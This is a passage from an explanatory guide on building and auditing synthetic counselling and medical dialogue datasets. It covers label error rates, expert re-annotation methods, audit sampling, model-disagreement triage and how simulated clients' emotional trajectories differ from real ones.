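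People can also check labels, but their judgments need checking too. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), third-year medical students read 651 simulated chats, each paired with a rare disease, and judged whether the patient could have it. In 578 cases the disease was the one the model had been asked to portray, and in the other 73 it was deliberately wrong. The students accepted 90.5% of the intended diseases, which suggests that fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but they also accepted 26% of the deliberately wrong diseases.

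This leaves the real error rate uncertain. If the students accepted every chat that fitted its intended disease and 26% of those that didn't, then the share that fitted, m, satisfies m + 0.26(1 − m) = 0.905. This makes m about 0.87, so about 13% of the labels are wrong. If the students also rejected some chats that did fit, the share of wrong labels is lower and could be zero. The calculation assumes that the students could spot natural mismatches as easily as planted ones.

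### When a model misreads the experts' categories

Even when the text is sound, a model may not label it as an expert would. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, built a simulated motivational interviewing counsellor and needed a model to code its turns. GPT-4o's codes matched the human ones for 53.6% of counsellor turns in AnnoMI and 47.2% in a second public dataset. BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 56.2% after fine-tuning on the second dataset. The right code was among BERT's five most likely choices 89.3% of the time, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose from those five, which raised accuracy to 72.8%.

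Models from 2026 come closer to experts' labels when they have a detailed written codebook, at least for categories on which the experts agree with each other. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) sorted therapists' turns into ten "moves", such as asking a question or challenging a belief. Five licensed psychologists who hadn't helped design the scheme independently labelled 19 transcripts of human therapy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled each of the same turns five times, and the researchers kept the majority answer.

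They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which reads like kappa. Their version gives partial credit when two annotators share some of the labels on a turn. The psychologists averaged 0.63 with one another, and the model averaged 0.64 with them. The averages conceal large differences between moves, as these figures from all the annotated transcripts show:

| Move | Psychologists with one another | Model with psychologists |
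|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Reflecting or validating | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Interpretation | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Challenge | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Supporting change | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The model may have an advantage because its label is the majority of five attempts, which reduces the effect of occasional errors, while each psychologist labelled a turn once. For the last two moves, agreement is low whoever does the labelling. Supporting change, which covers strengthening a client's hope, confidence and reasons for change, is central to motivational interviewing but rare, with 47 cases against 1,472 for inquiry. Someone building a dataset who looked only at the overall figure would not notice that labels for this move are close to unusable.

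Judging a therapist's skill over a whole session is harder still. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on checking transcripts of hour-long sessions against a 60-item list of what a competent therapist does. Two expert supervisors who rated the same ten sessions agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The best model's balanced accuracy was 0.72. This measure averages the model's accuracy on items the therapist handled properly and its accuracy on items the therapist didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The two figures are on different scales, so the model's result is much weaker than its closeness to the kappa suggests.

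The best model scored higher when it extracted passages from the transcript before judging each item (0.72) than when it judged first and explained afterwards (0.67). Adding a second model to criticise the answers lowered the score to 0.65.

An earlier test in other professions also found little benefit from extra reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' labels with those of experts in finance, law and biomedicine. Four general models averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy against the expert labels, and asking them to reason step by step lowered every average slightly. Models designed for long reasoning were rarely significantly better. Letting three models discuss their answers helped, but one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom changed its first label even when the others had the right one.

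A more expensive model may not help much either. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compares ratings by six models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with human ratings of qualities such as empathy and rapport. The models' costs differed about tenfold, but their intraclass correlations with the human ratings, a measure of agreement, ranged only from 0.71 to 0.80. Emotion was the exception, and the researchers used a different model to measure it.

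Models can also agree on a distinction that people haven't settled. In *Rolling With Resistance*, two judges from different model families sorted counsellors' replies into four types, according to how far each reply pursued the goal of change and how well it responded to the client. The judges' kappa was 0.61, while Fleiss' kappa among the human coders was 0.11. The human coders disagreed mainly about whether pushing an agenda counts as pursuing the goal. The two whose judgements were closest to the standard motivational interviewing scheme had a kappa of 0.52.

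### What wrong labels do to a test score

Wrong labels in a test set change a model's score even though the model itself is the same. Suppose that a classifier sorts client turns into change talk and everything else, with a true accuracy of a, and that a share e of the test labels is wrong. The classifier gets a point when it is right and the label is right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). With only two classes, it also gets a point when both are wrong, because they must then be wrong in the same way. That happens with probability (1 − a)e. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured score is:

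score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a classifier's true accuracy a is 0.90 and the label error rate e is 0.14, it answers 900 of 1,000 test turns correctly, and 774 of those have correct labels. Of the 100 it gets wrong, 14 have wrong labels that match its answer. Its measured accuracy is therefore 0.788, about 11 points too low. A perfect classifier would score only 0.86.

The errors also make it harder to tell whether new training data helped. They shrink the difference between two classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2e, which is 0.72 here, so a real improvement of five points is measured as 3.6 points. When both classifiers are tested on the same items, detecting the improvement takes roughly twice as many items as with error-free labels. Anyone who has estimated e from an expert-labelled sample can estimate the true accuracy as a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e).

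The independence assumption fails when the same model labels both the training and test data, because a classifier can learn the labeller's mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. A classifier that copied the labeller perfectly would score 1.00, though its true accuracy would be only 0.86. This caution applies to Lochstampfor and Roy's best classifier, which scored 79.7%. Its test conversations went through the same audit as its training conversations, so the score measures how well it reproduces those labels and may not measure how well it recognises what happened in the call.

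Labelling errors do the most damage in rare categories, such as sustain talk in AnnoMI. If a labeller misjudges whether an utterance is sustain talk 14% of the time, both for real cases and for other utterances, it finds about 464 of the corpus's 539 real cases and adds about 1,282 false ones. Nearly three-quarters of its sustain talk labels are then wrong.

### Why fluent text hides errors

Current models write clean, grammatical dialogue even when the content is wrong, so reviewers can't rely on clumsy language to spot errors. Reviewers without the relevant training tend to judge whether the conversation sounds like a consultation, which it usually does.

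Omissions are especially hard to see because a missing fact leaves no utterance to object to. A certified emergency professional judged 99% of the utterances in Ge and colleagues' finished dialogues to be consistent with the ambulance report, even though the dialogues left out 17% of the report's facts. *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes* found the same pattern in conversations that GPT-4o wrote for 47 clinical cases. The dialogues received good average ratings for coherence, medical accuracy and communication, but only 32% included the physical findings, 58% included test results, and none covered the course of treatment.

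Even clinically trained raters can miss errors if they have nothing to compare the dialogue with. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), three medically qualified raters scored 40 plastic surgery consultations on seven criteria. Average scores were about 4.5 out of 5 or higher throughout, and one model's dialogues received 5.00 for medical accuracy. The raters had no patient record and no real consultation for the same procedure, so a 5 for accuracy means only that nothing in the text looked wrong to them. A count across the dialogues showed that all 40 patients were women, a pattern no rater could have seen in a single transcript.

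When most ratings are high, it is also hard to distinguish good dialogues from bad ones. In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, 81% of the ratings of simulated patients were 4 or 5 out of 5, and the raters agreed too little for their scores to distinguish between three models.

Model judges are not a safe replacement for specialists. Ge and colleagues also had the emergency professional and two models rate dialogues from an adapted version of NoteChat, the earlier medical generator. The models rated 78% of the utterances as realistic, while the professional accepted 35%.

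Specialists find faults when asked to look for them. In *AgentClinic*, three physicians scored 20 simulated consultations from 1 to 10. They gave the simulated doctor an average of 6.2 for realism, and in their comments they noted poor opening statements, basic errors and too much focus on a single diagnosis.

A checklist of source facts is therefore more useful to a builder than a general quality score. Planting some wrong labels or altered facts among the dialogues before experts start correcting them is also useful, as the rare-disease researchers did with their 73 false diagnoses. The share of these that a reviewer accepts gives a rough idea of how many real errors are getting through.

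## Expert re-annotation and how to spend expert time

In re-annotation, experts check and correct the labels of synthetic dialogues, and sometimes the wording as well. A model can write 1,000 dialogues for about $10. An expert who spends ten minutes on each would need 167 hours, which would cost more than $8,000 at the $50 an hour Chen and colleagues paid their coaches. Most dataset builders therefore have to decide which dialogues the experts see and what they do with them.

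### From guidelines to audit

Experts who start correcting before they agree on the labels will correct the same mistake in different ways. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Write the guidelines. Each label needs a definition, clear examples, borderline cases that count and similar cases that don't. For sustain talk, "it's only beer" is a clear example. "They counted the cans" doesn't count, because the client is reporting what his partner did and isn't defending his drinking.
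2. Double-label a pilot. Two experts label the same few dozen dialogues separately, without seeing each other's labels or a model's.
3. Measure agreement for each label as well as overall, since a good average can hide a label that the experts apply almost at random.
4. Revise the guidelines wherever the experts disagreed, then repeat steps 2 and 3 on new dialogues. On the old ones, the experts would remember what they had settled.
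5. Correct the corpus. If experts may change the wording too, they should finish that first, because a rewritten turn may need a different label.
6. Audit the result. An expert who did none of the correcting labels a random sample from scratch, and the builder counts how often the corpus label differs.

A pilot can expose an unclear definition before experts apply it to the whole corpus, although it takes expert hours and adds almost no data. The human coders in *Rolling With Resistance*, for example, disagreed mainly about whether pushing an agenda counts as pursuing the goal of change, a question that written guidelines can settle.

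Guidelines usually keep changing after the pilot, which leaves the oldest labels out of date. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two education experts who labelled tutoring transcripts for six months and never revisited agreed labels, so their earliest labels follow older rules than their latest ones. Lu, Haduong and colleagues (2023), in *DIALGEN*, had the same problem with simulated calls to a car insurer because their instructions kept changing over two months. They took their synthetic test dialogues only from the final round. Dataset builders who can't relabel everything can at least relabel the categories whose definitions changed.

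### Editing a finished dialogue or correcting it as it grows

An expert can correct a dialogue after the model finishes it or step in while the model is still writing. Menini, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *First-AID*, built software that supports both approaches and compared them with writing dialogues by hand. In their dialogues, one speaker spreads hateful misinformation and the other answers with facts from a fact-checking article, a form of counterspeech.

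In the software's pre-compiled mode, the expert receives a finished dialogue and edits, deletes or adds turns. In its interactive mode, the model offers three versions of the next turn. The expert picks one, edits it or writes a new one, and the model continues from there. This lets the expert correct an error before it spreads to later turns. For example, if the model wrongly gives the warehouse worker two beers a night in his first message, an expert who corrects the number immediately may avoid having to correct every later turn about his drinking.

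Fifty fact-checkers and staff of anti-hate organisations tried each mode for 20 minutes. The interactive mode took 479 seconds per dialogue, against 825 for editing a finished one and 1,006 for writing by hand. But its dialogues averaged only four turns, against more than six for the finished ones, so it was only slightly faster per turn than editing.

Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, then used the software in a full project. Over 18 months, 23 experts produced 2,015 counterspeech dialogues in five languages. The repetition score in this table measures how much of the finished text consists of word sequences that occur more than once, so lower is better:

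| How the expert worked | Seconds per turn, 20-minute trials | Seconds per turn, full project | Repetition score, full project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 212 | 236 | 2.5 |
| Editing a finished dialogue | 132 | 96 | 4.3 |
| Choosing or rewriting each turn | 120 | 165 | 7.9 |

At $50 an hour, a six-turn dialogue in the full project would cost about $20 to write by hand, $14 to build turn by turn and $8 to edit.

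The two projects got different results on which assisted mode is faster, possibly because of the models used. Bonaldi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the finished dialogues, but it often refused to write hateful turns one at a time, so for the interactive mode they had to fine-tune a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on dialogues they had already collected. Its raw text was more than twice as repetitive as GPT-4o mini's, so the experts had more to repair. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the mode from that of the model, and a builder with one good model for both modes might get a different ranking.

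The experts whom Menini and colleagues interviewed had no single favourite method. They liked writing dialogues by hand because it did not introduce "biases beforehand", but it took the most effort. Complete generated dialogues were quick to correct, though one expert complained that the answers were repetitive and the dialogue "got stuck". The interactive mode left the experts in control, although the model sometimes wrote a line for the wrong speaker.

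Lu and colleagues had earlier tried something in between. ChatGPT wrote a call in about eight parts, and a reviewer corrected each part before asking for the next. Reviewers could also send a part back with an instruction, such as to have the caller correct an earlier statement. They labelled the facts in each turn during the same pass. For counselling sessions of 40 turns or more, this may be the most practical arrangement, because choosing every turn is slow and an early error in a finished session can affect dozens of later turns.

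Experts can also leave the text alone and correct only the labels. This is enough when the wording is acceptable, and it is the only option when builders need the text exactly as the model wrote it, for example to test a safety system. But relabelling can't restore a missing fact or make a client less compliant, so the expert can only label such a dialogue accurately or discard it.

### How much reviewers change

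The reviewers of the insurance dialogues edited 58% of the turns, deleted 20% of those the model wrote, and had the model rewrite some or all of a part about nine times per dialogue. The model was the spring 2023 version of ChatGPT. The reviewers weren't insurance professionals. Lu and colleagues recruited them through university listings and trained them for the task.

In *TalkFa*, Jamshidi, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, GPT-4o, to create three sets of Farsi dialogues. Two native speakers, both co-authors, reviewed every dialogue in turn. They revised 2,661 of the 4,184 dialogues (64%) that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs. They revised 17% of those it translated from English, mostly to improve fluency or adapt cultural references. Of the 2,070 dialogues it reworded from published plays, they revised 19.1% in the first round and 1.4% in the second.

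The more GPT-4o had to invent, the more the reviewers changed, and builders of other datasets can expect the same pattern. The reviewers knew the language and culture but had no professional expertise to apply, which everyday Farsi conversation doesn't require. A clinician reading a simulated consultation would look for different faults, so the percentages don't carry over to medicine or counselling.

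Jamshidi and colleagues treat the fall from 19.1% to 1.4% as a sign that the text had stabilised. It may have, but people who reread a text mostly notice the same kinds of problems as they did the first time. A rater from outside the team later gave 100 dialogues from this set an average of 3.5 out of 4 for naturalness, which is good but leaves more to improve than 1.4% suggests.

The share of text that reviewers change also depends on the reviewers. Bonaldi and colleagues measured the word-level edits between each draft and its final version, relative to length. The score was 0.11 for Spanish, 0.21 for Italian and between 0.51 and 0.56 for English, Maltese and Polish. They suggest that models write worse Polish and Maltese. That can't explain the English figure, so differences between the teams of reviewers probably contributed. English reviewers spent 286 seconds on each turn and Italian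 reviewers 68. The final English and Polish dialogues had repetition scores of about 3.4, against 7.0 for Italian and 8.3 for Spanish. A low rate of changes may therefore mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers worked quickly.

### What correction achieves

The most direct evidence that expert correction improves a model comes from a study of speech. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out to build a program that could tell whether a speaker in a short conversation was a person or a machine. Thirty-six graduate students rated the speaker on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, fillers like "um" and excessive agreement, from 1 (machine-like) to 5 (human-like). Three experts in human-computer interaction then reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them, typically by about two points.

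The researchers trained their program once on the original ratings and once on the revised ones. It first learns to predict the 18 ratings from the audio, then uses them to decide between human and machine. With the revised ratings, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 96.1% on 430 test conversations and from 82.3% to 97.4% on 192 conversations from outside collections.

Most of the improvement on outside data came from one collection of noisy telephone calls, where the program went from 40 correct out of 64 to 63. It got three more right in each of the other two collections. A more serious problem is that the experts knew which speakers were machines. An expert who knows that a voice is synthetic may well lower its score for rhythm, so the revised ratings may have given the program better clues to the answer without describing the speech more accurately. The first ratings came from people, so the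 experiment doesn't show what correcting a model's labels would achieve. Anyone who repeats the experiment should hide from the experts whatever the trained model will have to predict.

Experts also disagree with each other about the right label. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety system made by their employer, Sword Health, on 662 simulated mental-health conversations. Five licensed psychologists labelled each client turn as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others, without any machine labels to correct. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79 on whole conversations but only 0.60 on single turns.

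The psychologists differed mainly about when the risk began. At least two of them found a risk in 426 of the conversations. They placed its start at the same turn in 61% of these, one turn apart in 13% and further apart in 25%. Clients often approach the subject gradually, and experienced clinicians can reasonably differ about when hints become a warning. Labels for the exact turn will be noisier than labels that record only whether a conversation contains a risk.

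Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist flagged it. This gave 499 risky conversations, 73 of which only one psychologist had flagged. Changing only this rule, to require a majority, lowered the system's precision for threats to others from 0.84 to 0.55. The researchers prefer the first rule because missing a real threat is worse than a false alarm. That is sensible, but the rule also gives their company's product a better score. Releasing every expert's label along with the combined one lets other users apply the rule that suits their purpose.

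### When model-written text deserves an expert's hour

Matta and colleagues' objection to spending expert time on model-written text is strong where human conversations are available. Labelling a real session takes an expert about as long as labelling a synthetic one, so an expert who can choose between them should label the real one.

In the insurance project, Lu and colleagues had 34 real calls, which they couldn't publish, and could spare only seven of them for training. A model trained on 59 of the corrected synthetic calls (about 2,700 turns) did as well on real calls as one trained on those seven (about 1,300 turns). By this rough measure, a corrected synthetic turn was about half as useful for training as a real one.

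But they had very few real calls to label. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 for recording the facts of a call correctly by its end. The model trained on only the seven real calls scored 36.1, the one trained on only the synthetic calls scored 40.5, and the one trained on both scored 45.3. Even at half the value per turn, the synthetic calls were worth the reviewers' time. The experiment doesn't show how much the reviewers' corrections helped, because it included no model trained on uncorrected dialogues.

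Where real conversations can't be obtained, experts can edit synthetic dialogues or create them by talking to simulated speakers. In an hour, the counterspeech experts could edit about 37 turns of finished dialogue or write 15 by hand. Chen and colleagues' coaches could talk to three or more simulated novices in an hour, which produced new expert wording but left the novices' faults uncorrected. None of these projects compared the two methods for the same number of expert hours, so the choice depends on which side of the dialogue matters more to the dataset's builder. Talking to simulated clients gives better professional turns, and editing lets the expert correct the client's turns.

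The objection also applies to individual dialogues in a synthetic corpus. A replacement costs about a cent, so an expert who would have to rewrite most of a dialogue should delete it instead. The expert should record the reason for each deletion, because if the deleted dialogues are mostly the ones with hostile or confused clients, the corpus loses its most useful cases.

### Auditing a corpus with 100 dialogues

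An audit estimates how many errors remain, and a small one gives only a rough answer. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 dialogues with one label each. An expert labels 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds 14 wrong labels. The best estimate of the error rate is 14%, but another 100 dialogues might have contained ten errors or 19. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

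Here p is the error rate in the sample (0.14), n is the sample size (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 8.5% to 22.1%, so the corpus could plausibly contain between 85 and 221 wrong labels. An audit of roughly 340 dialogues would narrow the range to about three points either side of 14%.

Correcting the audited dialogues barely improves the corpus, because it removes 14 errors and leaves about 126 in the other 900 dialogues. The audit helps mainly by showing the expert what causes the errors. Labelling models tend to repeat the same mistake, like the program that counted "I don't have my credit card right now" as agreement to pay. If ten of the 14 errors have a single cause, changing the labelling instructions could remove most of the errors in the whole corpus before an expert reviews another dialogue. The builder then needs a new random sample to check the result,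 because the instructions were changed to fit the old one.

A random sample also provides almost no information about rare categories. If 20 dialogues (2% of the corpus) carry a label such as suicide risk, an audit of 100 dialogues will include about two of them, with a 12% chance of including none. Even if the audit finds two and both labels are right, the Wilson interval for that category's error rate runs from 0 to 66%.

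Stratified sampling solves this by choosing a set number of dialogues from each category. In this case the expert could check all 20 dialogues with the rare label and 80 of the other 980. Suppose that 8 of the 20 are wrong (40%) and 11 of the 80 (13.75%). The builder must then weight each rate by its category's share of the corpus, which gives an overall error rate of 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 13.75%, or about 14.3%. Counting 19 errors in 100 dialogues would give 19%, which is too high because rare cases make up 20% of the sample but only 2% of the corpus.

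Stratifying by label helps experts find dialogues that wrongly carry the rare label, but an audit of 80 of the other 980 dialogues will probably miss most of those that should carry it and don't. For a label like suicide risk, these missed cases matter more than false alarms, so it makes sense to also search the text for signs of risk and send the matches to an expert.

### Sending experts to the cases where models disagree

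Experts can find errors faster if something points them to the doubtful cases. He and colleagues used disagreement between models for this. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 turns by human tutors in real mathematics sessions, choosing from 30 labels according to an early version of the experts' guidelines. The researchers then scored each turn by how widely the models' answers were spread:

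D = −Σ p × log₂(p) / log₂(n)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum runs over all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all models agree and 1 when each gives a different label. If five of six models labelled "it's only beer" as sustain talk and one as neutral, D would be 0.25. If three chose sustain talk, two neutral and one change talk, D would be 0.56, and the turn would be a better use of an expert's time.

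The researchers selected 120 contested turns that covered many different pairs of competing labels. The two experts each labelled 60 of them and explained every choice, which took 2.8 hours each on average. A model then rewrote the guidelines using the experts' labels and reasons. To compare versions of the guidelines, the six models applied each one to 4,032 other turns that the experts had already labelled:

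| Guidelines the models followed | Agreement with the experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without expert help | 53.1% |
| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised from experts' answers to questions about contested cases (best variant) | 60.5% |
| Revised from experts' labels and reasons for contested cases | 64.9% |

Models couldn't improve the guidelines by analysing their own disagreements, because the disagreements didn't show which label was correct. Less than three hours of each expert's time helped the models more than six months of conventional revision. But the same two experts had already done the six months of work and labelled the test turns, so they knew what they meant by each label and only had to put it into words. New experts might need much longer, so the method is better seen as a way to write down a shared understanding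 than as a substitute for reaching one.

Models can also agree on a wrong label. Suppose that the 1,000-dialogue corpus contains 140 wrong labels and the models disagree on 200 dialogues, 80 of which are mislabeled. An expert who checks only those 200 corrects 80 errors, compared with about 28 in 200 dialogues chosen at random, but misses the 60 errors in dialogues where all the models agree. The builder also can't estimate the corpus's error rate from the contested cases, which would give 40% instead of 14%. Most of the checking time can go to contested cases, as long as a separate random sample remains for the audit.

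### Anchoring on the machine's label

People tend to stay close to a proposed answer once they have seen it, an effect called anchoring. An expert who sees "neutral" beside a client's turn has to find a reason to change it, instead of deciding on a label themselves. He and colleagues therefore hid the models' labels from the experts who labelled contested cases, along with which label had led the researchers to select each turn.

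The counterspeech project suggests a similar effect on wording. Experts who edited finished dialogues reduced the repetition score only from 4.8 to 4.3, while those who wrote by hand reached 2.5. Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that the model's draft partly biased the experts' choice of words.

Starting from the same machine labels may have made the two reviewers of the Farsi dialogues agree more often. GPT-4o labelled each dialogue taken from a play as negative, neutral or positive, and the reviewers checked its labels separately. They agreed with each other 96% of the time (kappa 0.93). When the outsider assessed 100 of the dialogues, agreement with the released labels was 87% (kappa about 0.81). But the two reviewers had also worked on the project together and could consult the full plays, which might explain the difference just as well.

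A builder can measure how much the machine's labels influence experts by hiding them on a random part of the corpus. Suppose the experts change 6% of the labels they can see, but their own labels differ from the hidden ones in 14% of cases. Some of the eight-point difference will be anchoring, where experts accept labels they wouldn't have chosen. The rest will be close calls in which either label is acceptable. Discussing a few dozen of the differing cases usually shows which is more common. If the machine's label is plainly wrong in many of them, the experts should label without suggestions, even though it takes longer.

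### Why reading one dialogue at a time misses a uniform corpus

Reviewers normally correct one dialogue at a time, so they can judge whether a client sounds believable, but not whether 300 other clients sound the same or whether all the patients are women, as in Haider and colleagues' surgery consultations.

*SafeTalkCoach* (Tabarsi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a comparison of ways to generate conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. In the simplest method, one prompt asked a model for several dialogues at once. A model judge gave these dialogues the maximum score of 3 for both naturalness and coherence, but reading them side by side showed that they followed almost identical patterns of interaction on different topics.

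Correcting each dialogue well doesn't ensure that the dataset as a whole resembles real conversations. Callers changed or corrected a fact in half of the real insurance calls but in only 14.5% of the synthetic ones, even though trained reviewers had edited most of the synthetic turns and the final instructions encouraged them to add more such changes. A call in which nobody corrects themselves looks normal, so a reviewer has no reason to flag it.

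Experts can spot this kind of uniformity if they see the dialogues together. A builder could print the clients' first messages from 50 dialogues on one page and their last messages on another. An experienced counsellor needs only a few minutes to notice that, say, 40 of the 50 clients open by naming their problem and close by thanking the counsellor for a new perspective. Rewriting those 40 endings would waste the counsellor's time, because the next batch from the same prompt will have the same pattern. It is better to change the prompt or the source material and generate the dialogues again.

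## How simulated speakers differ from real ones

Comparing the last messages of fifty synthetic chats can show that too many clients thank the counsellor for a new perspective, but not what led them to feel that way. Suppose a warehouse worker ends a chat with "feeling a bit better tbh". In a real conversation, he might have relaxed when the counsellor guessed that having a beer was his only time alone, become annoyed when she mentioned his partner, and then slowly come round. In a synthetic one, he might feel better at message 35 because the prompt asked for 40 messages and a gradual close. A model trained on many such synthetic chats would learn when clients cheer up without learning which replies help them.

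Process fidelity is how closely a synthetic conversation resembles a real one in the way it unfolds turn by turn, regardless of how it ends. Gong and colleagues measured it in ten counselling datasets. Their reference is ESConv, which contains 1,300 English text chats between people with a personal problem and crowdworkers who had learned to give peer support. Two other datasets are partly human. AnnoMI contains performed demonstrations, and PsyDial combines real counsellors' moves with model-written clients. The other seven are wholly synthetic, including three that the team generated with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which total 2,050 conversations.

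### Turning a chat into a distress curve

An inexpensive OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave every message one of 38 emotion labels, such as fear, self-doubt or gratitude. The researchers looked up each label in a dictionary that rates words from unpleasant (0) to pleasant (1), then subtracted the rating from one to get the message's distress score. A client's scores, in order, form a distress curve. Because chats differ in length, the researchers stretched or squeezed every curve to 20 points before averaging.

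They counted a client as recovered in any message that scored 0.33 or less, which includes hopeful and grateful messages but not neutral ones. In ESConv, the first such message comes 56% of the way through the chat on average. About half of the fall in distress happens in the last fifth of the chat. After the first recovered message, clients count as recovered in 53% of their remaining messages.

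Clients start in a negative mood in 95.2% of ESConv chats and end in a positive one in 67.3%. The synthetic corpora miss that second figure in both directions:

| Corpus | Who wrote it | Chats ending positive | Chats where the client's mood never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | People | 67.3% | 0.8% |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, model clients | 56.9% | 0.6% |
| PsyChain | Several models in a chain | 88.2% | 0.3% |
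| SimPsyDial | Two models | 84.2% | 1.5% |
| Cactus | One model with a plan | 78.2% | 4.0% |
| PsychEval | One model with a plan | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| The team's one-pass chats | One model | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| The team's two-agent chats | Two models | 19.5% | 43.7% |
| The team's first two-agent chats, with no set topic or length | Two models | 7.2% | 56.9% |

The prompts explain much of the difference between simulated and real speakers. SimPsyDial's counsellor has instructions to ask the client, late in the chat, to sum up what has improved. Each Cactus plan names the healthier thought that the client should reach. PsychEval's prompt calls for shifting emotions and some resistance in every session, and its clients switch between negative, neutral and positive moods more often than real ones do. In the team's two-agent chats, the client has instructions to stay with the emotion and avoid jumping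 to solutions. More than half of the clients in the first set never left the mood they started in.

Synthetic counsellors also use a narrower range of replies. In ESConv, no single type of reply makes up more than 24% of the supporters' turns. In PsychEval, questions and suggestions account for 94% of the counsellor's turns, and in the team's one-pass chats half the turns are affirmation or reassurance. ESConv's supporters talk about themselves in 12% of their turns, but synthetic counsellors almost never do. Professional counsellors usually avoid self-disclosure too, so this last difference isn't a fault in the models.

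### Whether the client responds to the counsellor

Two speakers who each follow a timetable can produce a believable distress curve without reacting to each other. To test for this, Gong and colleagues cut the chats into windows of three messages: client, counsellor, client. Y_t is the client's distress before the counsellor's reply (low, medium or high), X_t is what the counsellor did, and Y_t+1 is the client's distress afterwards. The researchers then calculated the conditional mutual information:

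I(X_t; Y_t+1 | Y_t) = Σ p(x, y, y′) × log₂ [ p(y′ | x, y) / p(y′ | y) ]

Here x is the reply, y the client's current state and y′ the next one. The fraction compares a prediction of the next state based on both the reply and the current state with one based only on the current state. If the reply adds nothing, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the total is 0 bits.

To illustrate the scale with an invented example, suppose that half of counsellors' replies to highly distressed clients are warm and half are flat. If 62.5% of the clients are still highly distressed after a warm reply and 77.5% after a flat one, the result is about 0.019 bits, the value for the counsellor's emotional tone in ESConv. If the figures are 67.5% and 72.5%, the result is about 0.002 bits, the value for the team's two-agent chats. The difference between warm and flat replies shrinks from 15 percentage points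 to five. Even among people, an observer can learn only a little from a single reply about how the client will feel next.

The raw number needs correcting for chance and for timing. In a small sample, some combinations of reply and reaction occur more often than others by chance, which looks like a link. With eight types of reply and three levels of distress, chance adds roughly 42 / (2N ln 2) bits for N windows, or 0.02 bits for 1,500 windows. The researchers therefore shuffled the replies among windows with the same starting state, recalculated, and subtracted the average result. They shuffled only within the same fifth of the conversation, to remove any link that exists only because counsellors make suggestions late and clients feel better late.

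The corrected values, in bits, are:

| Corpus | Type of reply | Emotional tone of reply |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| Cactus | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| The team's one-pass chats | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| The team's two-agent chats | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Every synthetic corpus scores less than half of ESConv's value for emotional tone. Cactus and PsychEval match ESConv for the type of reply, but this is weak evidence that their simulated clients respond to what the counsellor says. One model wrote both sides from a plan, so a suggestion and the relief that follows it may both come from the plan. PsyDial has a similar weakness because the model that filled in the client's messages could see the counsellor's later ones.

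The speakers in AnnoMI are all human, yet it scores below the team's one-pass chats on type of reply and only slightly above Cactus on tone. Its clients often say little more than "Right" or "Okay", and its sessions are demonstrations. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a corpus is synthetic. Anyone building a motivational interviewing corpus needs real motivational interviewing sessions to compare it with, since ESConv records peer support, not therapy.

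The emotion labels are another weak point, because the team checked them against two other models, not people. GPT-5.4 mini also translated the three Chinese corpora (PsyDial, PsychEval and SimPsyDial) into English before labelling, which may have lost some emotional distinctions. Translation can't explain the whole gap, because the English synthetic corpora score low too.

### Asking for a more realistic client

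The simplest remedy is to tell the model what is missing. Gong and colleagues wrote a separate instruction for each gap and compared 100 one-pass chats made with it to 100 made without it. The recovery instruction was that clients shouldn't feel better merely because the chat is progressing, and that relief should build over several messages. The emotional tone instruction was that a warm, fitting reply may slightly ease the client's distress, while a detached one may leave it unchanged or increase it.

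The team ran the experiment first with GPT-4o and then with three newer models. Each cell gives the value without the instruction and then with it:

| Model | Point where recovery begins | Share of relief in the last fifth | Response to emotional tone, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.001 → 0.002 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.001 → 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.005 → 0.002 |
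| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.009 → 0.008 |
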